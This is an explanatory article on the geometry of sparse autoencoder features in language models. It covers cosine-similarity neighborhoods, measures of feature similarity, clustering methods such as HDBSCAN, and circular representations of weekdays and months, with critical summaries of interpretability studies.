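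A model can have a concept that is missing from its map. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Goodfire removed about 3.5% of its Llama 3.3 70B features before release, some because they were dead and others because they were related to harmful content, mostly graphic descriptions of crime. A narrow topic can also take up a lot of room on a map. One of the larger dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

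## What it means for two features to be close

Comparing decoder directions directly avoids the distortions of a flat map. Neighborhood browsing starts from one feature, computes the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and every other direction in the dictionary, and lists the features with the highest values. For a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 features, this takes about 38 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Unlike a UMAP map, the list doesn't depend on a random seed or layout settings.

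A neighbor's cosine similarity matters as much as its label, because every feature has nearest neighbors, however far away they are. If the closest one has a cosine of only 0.09, about what random directions would give in this dictionary, a nearest-neighbor search still returns a list, and someone reading the labels may well find a theme in it.

### Three neighborhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known examples come from Templeton and colleagues, who browsed their three Claude dictionaries together. They could do this because they trained all three on the same layer, so the feature directions belong to the same space.

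Features for other San Francisco landmarks are near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are farther away, and those for tourist attractions on another continent, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, are farther still. As the distance grows, the relation changes from being in the same city to being the same kind of place. Cosine similarity combines both kinds of relatedness in one number, so a reader can't tell from that number which one applies.

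The features around the immunology feature progress from particular diseases to immune responses and then to the organ systems involved. The nearby features for legal and social immunity have little to do with medicine, so they may be close to the others because of the word "immunity" rather than a shared concept.

The neighborhood of the inner conflict feature mixes several senses of "conflict". For example, features for balancing tradeoffs are near features for opposing principles and legal conflict.

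Templeton and colleagues say that browsing by cosine "consistently surfaces" related features, but they chose these three examples and did not measure how often it works. Measuring this would require a random sample of features. For each one, a rater could look at its nearest neighbors mixed with randomly chosen features, without knowing which were which, and pick out the related ones. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know how meaningful the link between a bridge in California and a Scottish island is, because almost any two places could count as related.

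### Why related features might be close

Bricken and colleagues give two explanations for clumps of features, that the features are active together and that they have similar effects on the output. These explanations lead to different predictions about which features should be close.

The argument that features are close because they have similar effects is clearest in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. In that model, a feature acts almost directly on the logits, the scores the model gives to each possible next token, through a fixed matrix. Features that raise the same logits therefore need to produce similar patterns of neuron activity. In one of their examples, several features are active on periods in different contexts. All of them should predict a space followed by a capital letter, so their directions should be similar.

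The effects of two close features can still differ in detail. A broad feature for "the" in mathematical prose raises the logits of words like "denominator" and "theorem". A narrower feature from a larger dictionary, for "the" in machine learning, raises the logits of "dataset" and "classifier".

The base64 features help to separate the two explanations. The letter feature and the digit feature have similar directions, even though they are rarely active on the same token. Joint activity on single tokens can't easily explain this, but joint activity within a passage could, because a base64 string contains both letters and digits. A test of the joint activity explanation therefore has to specify how close in the text two features must be active to count as "together".

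Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that neither superposition nor a list of well-described features explains where the feature directions are. In its thought experiment, a researcher has a perfect SAE and an accurate description of every feature. The researcher gives someone else these descriptions and adds that the directions can go anywhere, as long as they are nearly perpendicular. The post claims that an activation space built from these instructions would be less useful to the model than the original, because the positions of the features carry information that the instructions leave out. Sending the whole decoder matrix would fix the copy, but it wouldn't be an explanation, since nobody understands what the matrix contains.

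The post's main evidence is that features for the days of the week lie on a circle in the right order, UMAP maps of features look richly structured, and features split into related ones in larger dictionaries. According to the post, a UMAP map "should be a random mess" if descriptions captured everything important.

The evidence from UMAP is weak, because UMAP can produce clumps from random points. The post also considers and rejects a more modest explanation, that correlations between features determine all the structure that matters. The experiment by Prieto and colleagues has since strengthened this explanation. Their network arranged the months in a circle using only records of which words occurred together, so even an ordered circle can come from correlations.

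The post's narrower point still holds, since a list of descriptions contains neither the correlations nor the angles. Apollo Research leaves open whether the missing account will add to superposition, replace it, or consist of separate explanations for separate shapes. As an example of a replacement, the post describes a space in which distance corresponds to difference in meaning. Sentences about blue boats would be near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about other boats. An SAE could find clusters in this space even if they were only a by-product of how it was organized.

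### Three measures of similarity

Two features can be close in direction, activity or effect. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for each kind of closeness. The paper uses the formulas to compare features from different dictionaries, but they also work within a single dictionary. In these formulas, fⱼ is the activation of feature j on a given token, dⱼ is its decoder direction scaled to length one, and E is an average over tokens.

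Decoder similarity is the cosine used so far:

⟨dⱼ, dₖ⟩

Activation similarity compares how strongly the two features are active, token by token:

E[fⱼ fₖ] / √(E[fⱼ²] E[fₖ²])

The cosine similarity between two features' activations is 0 if the features are never active on the same token and 1 if their activations are always in the same proportion. If one feature is active on 100 tokens and another on 25 of those, all at the same strength, the similarity is 25/√(100 × 25) = 0.5. The value expected by chance depends on how common the features are. Two unrelated features that are each active on 1% of tokens at constant strength have a similarity of 0.01, but if each were active on half of all tokens, it would be 0.5.

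Causal similarity compares what happens to the model's output when each feature is removed. Let F be the part of the model that turns the activation vector x into logits. Removing feature j changes the logits by

eⱼ = F(x − fⱼ dⱼ) − F(x)

and the similarity is

E⟨eⱼ, eₖ⟩ / √(E‖eⱼ‖² E‖eₖ‖²)

This is also a cosine, taken between two long lists that contain the change in every logit on every token.

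| Similarity | What it compares | Range | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Directions in activation space | −1 to 1 | Only the SAE's weights |
| Activation | Activity on the same tokens | 0 to 1 | Running the model and SAE on text |
| Causal | Changes in the output after removal | −1 to 1 | Rerunning the later layers with each feature removed |

Feature maps use decoder similarity largely because it takes little compute. The other two measures also depend on the text used to compute them, so two features can be similar on news articles and dissimilar on code.

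### How far one similarity constrains another

Suvorikova and colleagues use two small examples to prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when the SAE reconstructs every activation vector perfectly.

Suppose every activation vector lies along one direction g, with a positive strength z that varies from token to token. Features j and k both have decoder direction g. Feature j has activation z when z is at most 2 and is otherwise inactive, while feature k has activation z only when z is above 2. Exactly one of them is active on each token, and it reconstructs the vector. Their decoder similarity is 1, but their activation similarity is 0.

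For the opposite case, suppose every vector is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. One feature has direction g₁ and the other has direction g₂, and both always have activation z. The reconstruction is again perfect, but decoder similarity is 0 and activation similarity is 1.

These examples prove that such cases are possible, but not that SAEs usually learn them. A standard ReLU or JumpReLU encoder couldn't produce the low-strength feature in the first example, because the feature would have to stop activating as the input along its own direction grew stronger. In the second example, the sparsity penalty would favor replacing the pair with a single feature along g₁ + g₂.

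In real dictionaries, features can respond to the same thing even though their decoder directions differ. In a replication published alongside the study by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda found that more than half of an SAE's features were very rarely active and had almost the same encoder weights but different decoder directions. On one input, 95% of these rare features were active at once. A map of decoder directions would not show this similarity.

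Causal similarity depends partly on activation similarity. Suppose that the later layers respond linearly, so that a small change v in the activation vector always changes the logits by Jv, where J is a fixed matrix. Suvorikova and colleagues show that causal similarity is then a product:

activation similarity × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

A cosine is at most 1 in absolute value, so the absolute value of causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity. If two features have an activation similarity of 0.2, their causal similarity is between −0.2 and 0.2, whatever their directions.

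This product separates Bricken and colleagues' two explanations. Activation similarity measures joint activity, and the cosine between Jdⱼ and Jdₖ measures how similar the output effects are. A low causal similarity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that two features affect the output differently. Two features for periods, one active only in legal text and the other only in novels, could raise exactly the same logits and still have a causal similarity of zero, because they are never active on the same token. The cosine alone is the better measure of whether two features push the output the same way.

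Decoder similarity doesn't determine that factor either, because J can stretch some directions and shrink others. Suppose two features have decoder directions u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. Their decoder similarity is 0.98. If J maps u to zero but not v, the features have exactly opposite effects on the logits. If J instead shrinks u to a twentieth of its length, leaves v at full length and keeps the two perpendicular, the cosine between the effects is still −0.6. Conversely, features with perpendicular decoder directions can have identical effects.

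In real models, the later layers aren't linear, so J changes from token to token. The bound then uses a version of activation similarity that gives more weight to tokens where the output is more sensitive to the features. It also includes an error term, which can be large when removing a feature changes the activation vector a lot. Suvorikova and colleagues used activation similarity in their experiments, so they don't show how often the three measures disagree in practice.

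### Whether decoder cosine tracks meaning

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, provide the most direct measurements of how similarity in meaning relates to cosine similarity. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and paired features from different training runs one-to-one so that the total cosine similarity was as high as possible. A language model described each feature, and another rated the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. The ratings are averages over 20 pairs in each range of cosine similarity.

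| Cosine of the matched pair | Number of pairs | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

The ratings rise steadily with the cosine, which is good evidence that decoder directions carry information about meaning. Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, where the nearest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature would have a cosine of about 0.14, so pairs in the lowest range are no closer than could be expected by chance. Even pairs with a cosine between 0.34 and 0.58, far above chance, had an average rating of only about 4.

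A matched pair from two training runs is often the same feature learned twice, while neighbors on a feature map usually come from one dictionary, where a second copy of a feature would add little. So the high ratings in the top range don't show that map neighbors mean nearly the same thing. The lower ranges are more relevant to browsing, and their descriptions have only a modest amount in common. Song and colleagues were studying whether features recur across seeds, so they had no reason to rate neighbors within a dictionary.

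### Whether it tracks effects

The evidence on features' effects is less favorable. Bricken and colleagues compared features from two one-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. They couldn't use decoder cosines because the models' neurons don't correspond, so they compared activations and logit weights. Logit weights are the amounts by which a feature raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token.

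The features for Arabic script in the two models had an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit weight correlation of only 0.23. In the most extreme case, the activation correlation was 0.98 and the logit weight correlation was negative. Both features in that pair respond to abbreviations for the journal PLOS ONE in citations and predict the period that follows, which is the only token that matters. The negative correlation comes from tiny weights on tokens that neither model would have predicted.

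When Bricken and colleagues counted only the token that actually came next, effects and activations agreed closely. Part of this agreement follows from how they defined their score, which multiplies a feature's activation by its logit weight and is therefore zero wherever the feature is inactive. Still, the PLOS ONE case shows that a low similarity of effects can result from counting every token in the vocabulary equally.

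In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested whether cosine similarity can identify which features influence others in the next layer. They trained SAEs on three parts of Pythia-160M: the residual stream after layer 7, the update that layer 8's neurons add to it, and the residual stream after layer 8. They looked for triples in which a feature of the earlier stream and a feature of the update together predict a feature of the later stream. They then removed the update feature and counted the effect as strong if the later feature's activation changed by at least two standard deviations.

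Of 262,735 candidate triples, 14.5% had a strong effect. When the update feature and the later feature had a cosine of at least 0.7, the share rose to 70.2%, so a high cosine is a good sign of influence. But most strong effects occurred without a high cosine. In 88.0% of the strong triples, neither the earlier feature nor the update feature had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the later feature, and in 62.1% neither reached 0.4.

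These thresholds are strict. In 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.4 is more than eleven standard deviations from zero, and Droste and colleagues found that most strong triples had a moderate cosine between the update and the later feature, so a cosine below 0.4 doesn't mean that two directions are unrelated. In Gemma 3 4B, where they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates, a smaller share of strong triples, 53.6%, had both cosines below 0.7. The experiment also concerns influence from one layer to the next, not closeness within one dictionary.

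One likely reason for the misses is that a feature's activation depends on its encoder weights, not its decoder direction. Nanda's replication found a median cosine of only 0.5 between the two for the same feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a feature has the right decoder direction but almost never activates because its value is rarely among the K largest. The paper also measured how specific the effect of removing each feature was. This specificity had a correlation of 0.657 with the cosine between decoder and target directions, so the cosine accounted for less than half of the variance.

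A feature may not have a single effect to compare with another feature's. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed single features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts each and recorded the change in the logits. Removing a given feature always changes the layer 12 activation vector along the same line, and only the size of the change varies. If the later layers were linear, the changes in the logits would also lie along one line.

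Hoang and colleagues used three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, and selected features that help the model recall which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, only 25 changed the logits in one consistent direction. About a fifth had effects with some simpler structure, most often several shared directions. The remaining effects were too scattered to classify or matched none of the patterns the researchers tested for.

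Features involved in copying words or following rules given in the prompt were even less consistent. Of the 239 features selected across tasks and SAEs, three had a single direction of effect. This makes sense because a feature that helps to copy a word has to raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

Hoang and colleagues used strict criteria for a consistent direction and looked only at next-token logits. A feature can have a consistent theme without changing the same logits each time. For example, when Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge, using many different words.

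The result still limits how well decoder cosine can predict whether two features have similar effects. Two features with identical decoder directions would have the same effect if they were equally active on the same token. But if one is active in recipes and the other in court records, later layers may turn the same direction into different outputs.

### What opposite directions mean

A cosine of −1 between two features more often results from the rule that activations can't be negative than from opposite meanings, such as hot and cold. Suppose a language model uses one direction for a quantity that can be above or below its average. A feature along that direction can represent only the values above average, so the SAE needs another feature, pointing the other way, for the values below it.

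Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many such pairs among features that are active on a large share of tokens. For each feature, they looked for a partner with nearly opposite encoder weights and a nearly opposite decoder direction. They multiplied the two cos
ine similarities, which gives 1 for an exact opposite (−1 × −1). Most of these features scored above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern held for GPT-2 and Gemma and for both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

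*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains the pairs by solving for the best SAE to represent a single number. The best SAE uses one feature if the number is rarely active, and two features with opposite directions if it is active most of the time. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative activations, which strongly supports this explanation.

Two features with opposite directions can represent the same quantity, with one active when it is above its average and the other when it is below. Such a pair is easy to misread on a map. Cosine distance puts the two features as far apart as possible, so each comes last in the other's list of neighbors. Their activation similarity is also close to zero, because they are not active at the same time. But they share a quantity, and in that sense they are more closely related than most neighbors. Looking at the lowest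 cosines as well as the highest would reveal these pairs.

SAEs that allow negative activations also show that opposite directions need not have opposite meanings. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose positive side activates on a sentence about an education campaign and whose negative side activates on text about Murdoch-owned media and on product pitches. These subjects are different but not opposite, and the paper warns against assuming that two-sided features generally represent opposed concepts.

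## Grouping features into clusters

To describe a whole dictionary rather than one feature's neighborhood, researchers sort its features into clusters, so readers can look through a few hundred groups instead of 16,384 separate labels. Researchers can group features by decoder direction or by which ones activate together. Some methods assign every feature to a group regardless of the data, so a list of clusters is not in itself evidence that the features form distinct groups.

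Clustering the decoder directions in the full space avoids the distortions that UMAP introduces, and a map can still display the clusters afterwards. The islands on a flat map are a less reliable guide because UMAP can tear one group into several, which is one reason its documentation calls clustering its output "somewhat controversial". According to UMAP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the algorithm also pulls connected groups together, which makes them easier to separate. Bricken and colleagues relied on this when they clustered features in ten UMAP dimensions, but the sharp boundaries in such a result come partly from UMAP.

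### How HDBSCAN works

HDBSCAN is the density-based algorithm that Bricken and colleagues used. The documentation of hdbscan, a software library for it, describes five steps.

The first step pushes isolated points further away, so that a stray point can't form a bridge between two groups. The core distance of a feature is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor. HDBSCAN replaces the distance d(a, b) between two features with

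max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}

Suppose k is 3 and features A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.9, so their cosine distance is 0.1. If A's third-nearest neighbor is at a distance of 0.8, HDBSCAN treats A and B as at least 0.8 apart.

HDBSCAN then joins all the features into a tree, using the set of links with the smallest total distance. It removes the links one at a time, longest first, which breaks the tree into smaller pieces. If a piece splits and one part is below the minimum cluster size set by the user, HDBSCAN treats that part as features dropping out of the cluster rather than as a new cluster.

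The last step decides which clusters to keep, since large ones contain smaller ones. With λ = 1/distance, the stability of a cluster is

Σ (λₚ − λ_birth)

summed over its features p. Here λ_birth belongs to the distance at which the cluster separated from its parent, and λₚ to the distance at which feature p dropped out or the cluster split. HDBSCAN keeps a cluster if its stability is higher than the combined stability of the clusters inside it. Every feature outside the kept clusters gets the label "noise".

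### Clusters in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B

In an informal study, researchers ran HDBSCAN on the decoder directions of Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small and of the 16,384-feature Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, one layer at a time. In one run, they set both the minimum cluster size and k to 3. They also set HDBSCAN to stop splitting clusters below a threshold of 0.3, which, in cosine distance, corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.7.

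Many clusters in GPT-2 Small are easy to interpret. One has 17 features for compass directions, including "northern", "southern" and "Western". Another has five features for different uses of the word "side", and a third covers "points" as percentages, scores and directions. A cluster of eight features contains the days of the week and "Yesterday", and the days also form a circle.

The compass cluster comes from the SAE at the input to the first layer, where the residual stream holds only information about each token and its position. The cluster therefore shows that GPT-2 starts with similar vectors for the compass words, not that it computes a concept of direction. The clusters for "side" and "points" each group different meanings of one word, much as the neighborhood of the immunology feature in Claude 3 Sonnet included legal immunity.

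HDBSCAN did not assign most features to a cluster. In every layer of Gemma 2 2B, it labeled more than 90% of features as noise. In GPT-2 Small, it clustered at most about 35% of features, and only in one layer. With some settings, it also labeled more than 90% of the features in GPT-2 Small's last layer as noise.

The clusters were also small. The day-of-the-week cluster in layer 5 is number 1,296, and the library numbers clusters from zero, so that layer had at least 1,297 clusters. If at most 35% of its 24,576 features were in clusters, the average cluster had fewer than seven features. The team's UMAP plots show clearly separated groups, but they leave out the noise features, and leaving those out would make almost any dictionary look more clustered.

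### Isolated features or a strict method?

A feature that HDBSCAN labels as noise may still be meaningful and have related features. *Clustering without clusters* (2026), a study of brain recordings, similarly warns that the noise label doesn't measure a recording's quality.

HDBSCAN can label two features with nearly identical directions as noise, because a pair is below the minimum cluster size of 3. It can also discard members of a looser family. Suppose ten features separate from the rest of the dictionary at a distance of 0.8. At a distance of 0.5, four of them drop out and the other six split into two groups of three, which stay whole down to a distance of 0.2. The λ values for these distances are 1.25, 2 and 5. The family's stability is 10 × (2 − 1.25) = 7.5, while the two small groups have a combined stability of 6 × (5 − 2) = 18. HDBSCAN therefore keeps the small groups and labels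 the other four as noise, even though each has a cosine of at least 0.5 with another member of the family. In Gemma 2 2B, a cosine of 0.5 is 24 standard deviations above the average for random directions.

The difference between the two models may be due more to their SAEs than to the models themselves. The GPT-2 dictionaries have 32 features per dimension and the Gemma ones have about seven. Each feature is likely to have more close neighbors in a dictionary with more features per dimension.

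The results are evidence against most features belonging to tight, well-separated clusters. They are compatible with groups of related features that blend into one another, like those around immunology, without gaps where HDBSCAN could separate them. One could test this directly by comparing the nearest-neighbor cosines of the features that HDBSCAN labeled as noise in Gemma with the 0.08 or 0.09 expected for random directions. Features near that level are isolated, and those far above it have related features that HDBSCAN missed.

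### Grouping directions by a shared subspace

Density clustering works poorly if a concept spans a plane or a larger subspace. Two perpendicular directions in the same plane have a cosine similarity of 0, so HDBSCAN would join them only through a chain of features between them. Subspace clustering groups features whose directions nearly fit into a common low-dimensional space.

One version, k-subspace clustering, begins with a fixed number of subspaces. It assigns each decoder direction to the subspace that explains the most of it, refits each subspace to its members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Every feature is assigned to a group, even if it is unrelated to any other feature.

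Any four directions fit into four dimensions, so the low dimension of a group of features means little unless the group has many more features than dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, report such a surplus in clusters of SAE decoder directions. They interpret it as a sign that an SAE is using several features to represent one multi-dimensional feature of the model.

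### A search for belief geometries

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, used subspace clustering to look for simplices, shapes that could represent a model's uncertainty about which situation it is in. With three possible situations, the simplex is a triangle, and the model could represent its three probabilities as a point inside it. Each corner would stand for certainty about one situation, and the center for an even split. With four situations, the simplex is a tetrahedron. Small transformers trained on artificial sequences do form such triangles.

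Levinson took the 16,384 features of a Gemma Scope SAE from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and clustered them twice, once into 512 groups and once into 768. For groups with at least three dimensions, Levinson collected each group's contribution to the residual stream across many tokens and trained a network to fit these points inside a simplex. Thirteen groups, with 4 to 26 features each, fit a simplex with three or four corners well enough to test further. As a control, Levinson divided the features at random into groups of the same sizes, and three of these random groups passed the same filter. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, a difference this large in favor of the real groups would occur only about 1% of the time. However, the two clusterings overlap, so they don't provide independent evidence.

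The main test was whether a token's position in the simplex predicts the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature in the group does. Three of the 13 groups passed for tokens near the corners and four for tokens in the interior. Two groups passed in both regions, so five passed in at least one. None of the three random groups passed in either region.

Levinson calls this 5-to-0 contrast the central result, but it is weak evidence. If passing were unrelated to whether a group was real, the five that passed out of 16 would all have been real about 29% of the time.

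The test also can't easily rule out what Levinson calls a tiling artifact, in which features cover separate contexts and the model isn't mixing anything. Levinson argues that the best single feature would then predict as well as the position in the simplex. But if one feature is active in each of three contexts, the feature for the first can't distinguish the second from the third, while the position in the simplex can. The position could therefore predict better even though the model never represents a mixture. Comparing the position with all of the group's features together would be fairer. The interior test is less affected by this problem because it leaves out the tokens near the corners.

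Levinson also pushed the model's activations toward a chosen corner and had another model judge whether the text changed as expected. The random groups scored 0.15 to 0.36, which overlapped with the scores of most real groups. A group of six features that had also passed the prediction test near the corners scored highest, at 0.42. Levinson interprets this group's corners as third-person, first-person and second-person text.

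The features' labels fit this interpretation poorly. The feature that accounts for 97% of the activity at the first-person corner is labeled as being about non-profit organizations and donations, and the one that accounts for 99% at the third-person corner is labeled as being about code. The judge also could not reliably recognize second-person text, even without intervention. Levinson presents the results as preliminary, and they are better evidence for a few interesting groups of features than for belief tracking.

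### Families of features that are active together

Clustering features by joint activity requires no assumption about decoder directions. In an early example, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on text embeddings of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts, rather than on the activations of a language model as it reads. They then looked for feature families, each with a broad parent feature and several narrower children.

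One study measured the strength of the link between two features as how often both were active on the same abstract, divided by how often one of them was active. It dropped links weaker than 0.1, built the tree with the largest total strength from the rest, and pointed each link from the more common feature to the rarer one. Each family consists of a parent feature at the top and the features reached by following the links down from it. The study then removed the parents and repeated the process, for three rounds in total, to find smaller families that overlap with the first ones.

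A typical family had five to seven features. GPT-4o wrote a description of each family and used it to predict which abstracts would activate its members. Depending on the SAE, between 23% and 41% of features belonged to a family whose description predicted activations well. O'Neill and colleagues found that the low-quality families were mostly spurious.

The procedure would produce a hierarchy from almost any data, because it always builds a tree and puts the more common feature on top. In the astronomy SAEs, child features were active with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with one another, as expected in a real hierarchy, but in the machine learning SAEs the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. O'Neill and colleagues also searched the decoder matrix for clusters and found no meaningful ones, so features that are active together don't necessarily have decoder directions that cluster.

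### When similar directions are redundant

A tight cluster may contain several copies of one feature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, studied this in more than 600 SAEs, counting two features as redundant if their decoder cosine was at least 0.7. They ranked features by dominance, a feature's average share of the SAE's total activation. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of features, which matter most to the reconstruction, had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average feature.

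Zhang and Wang give good evidence that such pairs are related. Across 95,206 pairs from 136 SAEs, pairs with a higher decoder cosine also had more similar descriptions (rank correlation 0.42). But "redundant" is too strong for many of them, because at a cosine of 0.7 each direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. Zhang and Wang also compared the tokens on which the two features in a pair are active, using pairs with a cosine below 0.3 and similar activity levels as a control.

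| Tokens on which the two features are active | Cosine of at least 0.7 | Cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same | 27.4% | 2.1% |
| One set largely inside the other | 16.1% | 1.2% |
| Largely separate | 21.6% | 80.0% |
| Partly overlapping | 34.9% | 16.7% |

Only about a quarter of the high-cosine pairs look like duplicates. In one pair from Pythia-160M, with a cosine of 0.76, one feature is active on "they" and the other on "he" or "she". Merging them would lose the difference between singular and plural.

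Zhang and Wang use the term "feature sharding" for cases where an SAE divides one direction among features that are active in different contexts. In their main example, one feature is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "his", and they share only 7 of 366 tokens. Adding either feature's direction to the model's activations after phrases like "The committee's primary" made the word "aim" more likely by a similar amount. Zhang and Wang chose that word after an exploratory search, so the example shows that sharding can happen but not how common it is. They also had a language model compare the contexts of pairs of similar features that are active on separate tokens. It consistently identified the two features as branches of one category in only 16% of cases, compared with 3% for controls, and had too little evidence to judge in about half.

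### Using clusters and checking them

Clusters can save a reader work, since the team that ran HDBSCAN found groups whose theme was clearer from all the features together than from any single label. Researchers can also treat a cluster as a unit when they change a model's behavior or trace its causes. Otherwise, a concept split among several features might look unimportant because each feature contributes little. When O'Neill and colleagues adjusted whole families of features to steer a literature search, the results were about as accurate as with single features. Only turning a family down worked better than asking a language model to rewrite the query.

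A third use is to find the subspace that corresponds to a cluster. A researcher reconstructs activations with only the cluster's features and keeps the directions in which the reconstructions vary most. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tried this with clusters based on cosine similarity, excluding those with three or fewer features, but the cluster sizes were very uneven.

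Before relying on a cluster, a researcher should check that it appears under more than one choice of settings. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which clusters text embeddings, ran HDBSCAN with 980 combinations of minimum cluster size and k on each of 12 topics. *Clustering without clusters* tracked the number of clusters and the share of points labeled as noise as the minimum cluster size grew, to distinguish several real groups from a single continuum with a shrinking core. Running the same sweep on random directions that are spread as unevenly as the real feature directions would show how many clusters HDBSCAN finds by chance.

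The cluster should also pass a test on information that the clustering didn't use. If features were grouped by cosine similarity, a high average cosine within the group is not further evidence for the cluster. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) first selects features that respond to informal language across several languages, then compares their decoder directions with those of 1,000 random features. The selected features were closer together, especially in a later layer. The paper measures this in the full space and uses its flat map only as an illustration. For a cluster of similar directions, the test would instead be whether its features are active in related contexts or have similar effects.

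Comparing features by their effects can change which ones are grouped together. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) started from a wedding feature in the first Gemma 2B model and collected related features by decoder cosine similarity and by similarity of effects. Both methods found features for marriage and "wife". Only cosine similarity found features for parents and siblings, and only similarity of effects found features for wedding invitations, ceremonies, and the bride and groom. The researchers decided by hand which features fitted, so their finding that effects give more coherent groups needs a blind test.

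## Circles, curves and parallelograms among features

Several features together can trace a shape that none of them shows alone. One feature may be active on "Monday" and another on "Tuesday", each with a single direction, but together the weekday features can reconstruct a circle with the days in order. Researchers have found much better evidence for circles and other curves than for parallelograms like the one said to connect "man", "woman", "king" and "queen".

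### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear case in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They sorted about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters by the angles between their decoder directions. For each cluster, they reconstructed activations using only its features and plotted the results with PCA. Each dot on these plots is a token in a text, not a feature as on a feature map.

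A search of about 500 clusters found three circles, for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century, each in order. The circles usually appear in the second and third PCA directions. The first direction measures overall strength, which sets the radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

To rely less on visual inspection, Engels and colleagues also defined when a two-dimensional pattern is more than a pair of ordinary features. They call a pattern reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or that are never active together, like breeds of dog. A circle can't be split either way, because a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to two values, and most points have two nonzero coordinates. On a score that combines the two tests, the days ranked 9th of the 1,000 clusters, the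 years 15th and the months 28th.

For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, with 65,536 features, Engels and colleagues linked each feature to its two nearest neighbors, cut links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. They searched about 2,000 of the resulting 2,700 clusters and again found circles for days and months, but nothing else as clear. "Weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. In total, they found five circles among some 2,500 clusters in two models. They don't know whether such shapes are rare, have more than two dimensions, or were missed by their clustering.

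### Testing whether the model uses the circle

A circle could be a by-product that the model never uses. Engels and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly. GPT-2 has both circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, so having the circles is not enough to do the arithmetic.

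To intervene in Mistral, they learned a linear map that sends the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle, with day a at

(cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7)

To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation vector from a prompt about Thursday. The two coordinates in the plane were therefore nearly enough to determine which day the model used. When they also tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

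That circle came from the arithmetic prompts, so Engels and colleagues repeated the test with the plane they had found by clustering SAE features. They measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8, the SAE plane scored −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the circle fitted to the prompts. When they applied both layer 8 circles at layer 6, the SAE circle scored −2.32 and the prompt-fitted circle scored 0.03, which is essentially no effect. This is strong evidence that the cluster picked out a plane that Mistral uses.

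It is less certain that the model uses the whole circle rather than only seven points on it. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies a little toward Sunday, and "very late on Monday" a little toward Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) considers whether weekdays in ordinary text might instead land between the seven points because the surrounding text shifts all seven days equally in the same direction. To separate the two explanations, it takes excerpts that end in a weekday, swaps in each of the seven days, and subtracts the average of the seven activations from each, which removes any common shift.

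Engels and colleagues saw "very late" move every day toward the next one on the circle. A shift common to all the days can't explain this, because it would push days on opposite sides of the circle in opposite directions around it. But the phrases were artificial, so they don't show that ordinary text fills the gaps between days.

### Why a circle forms

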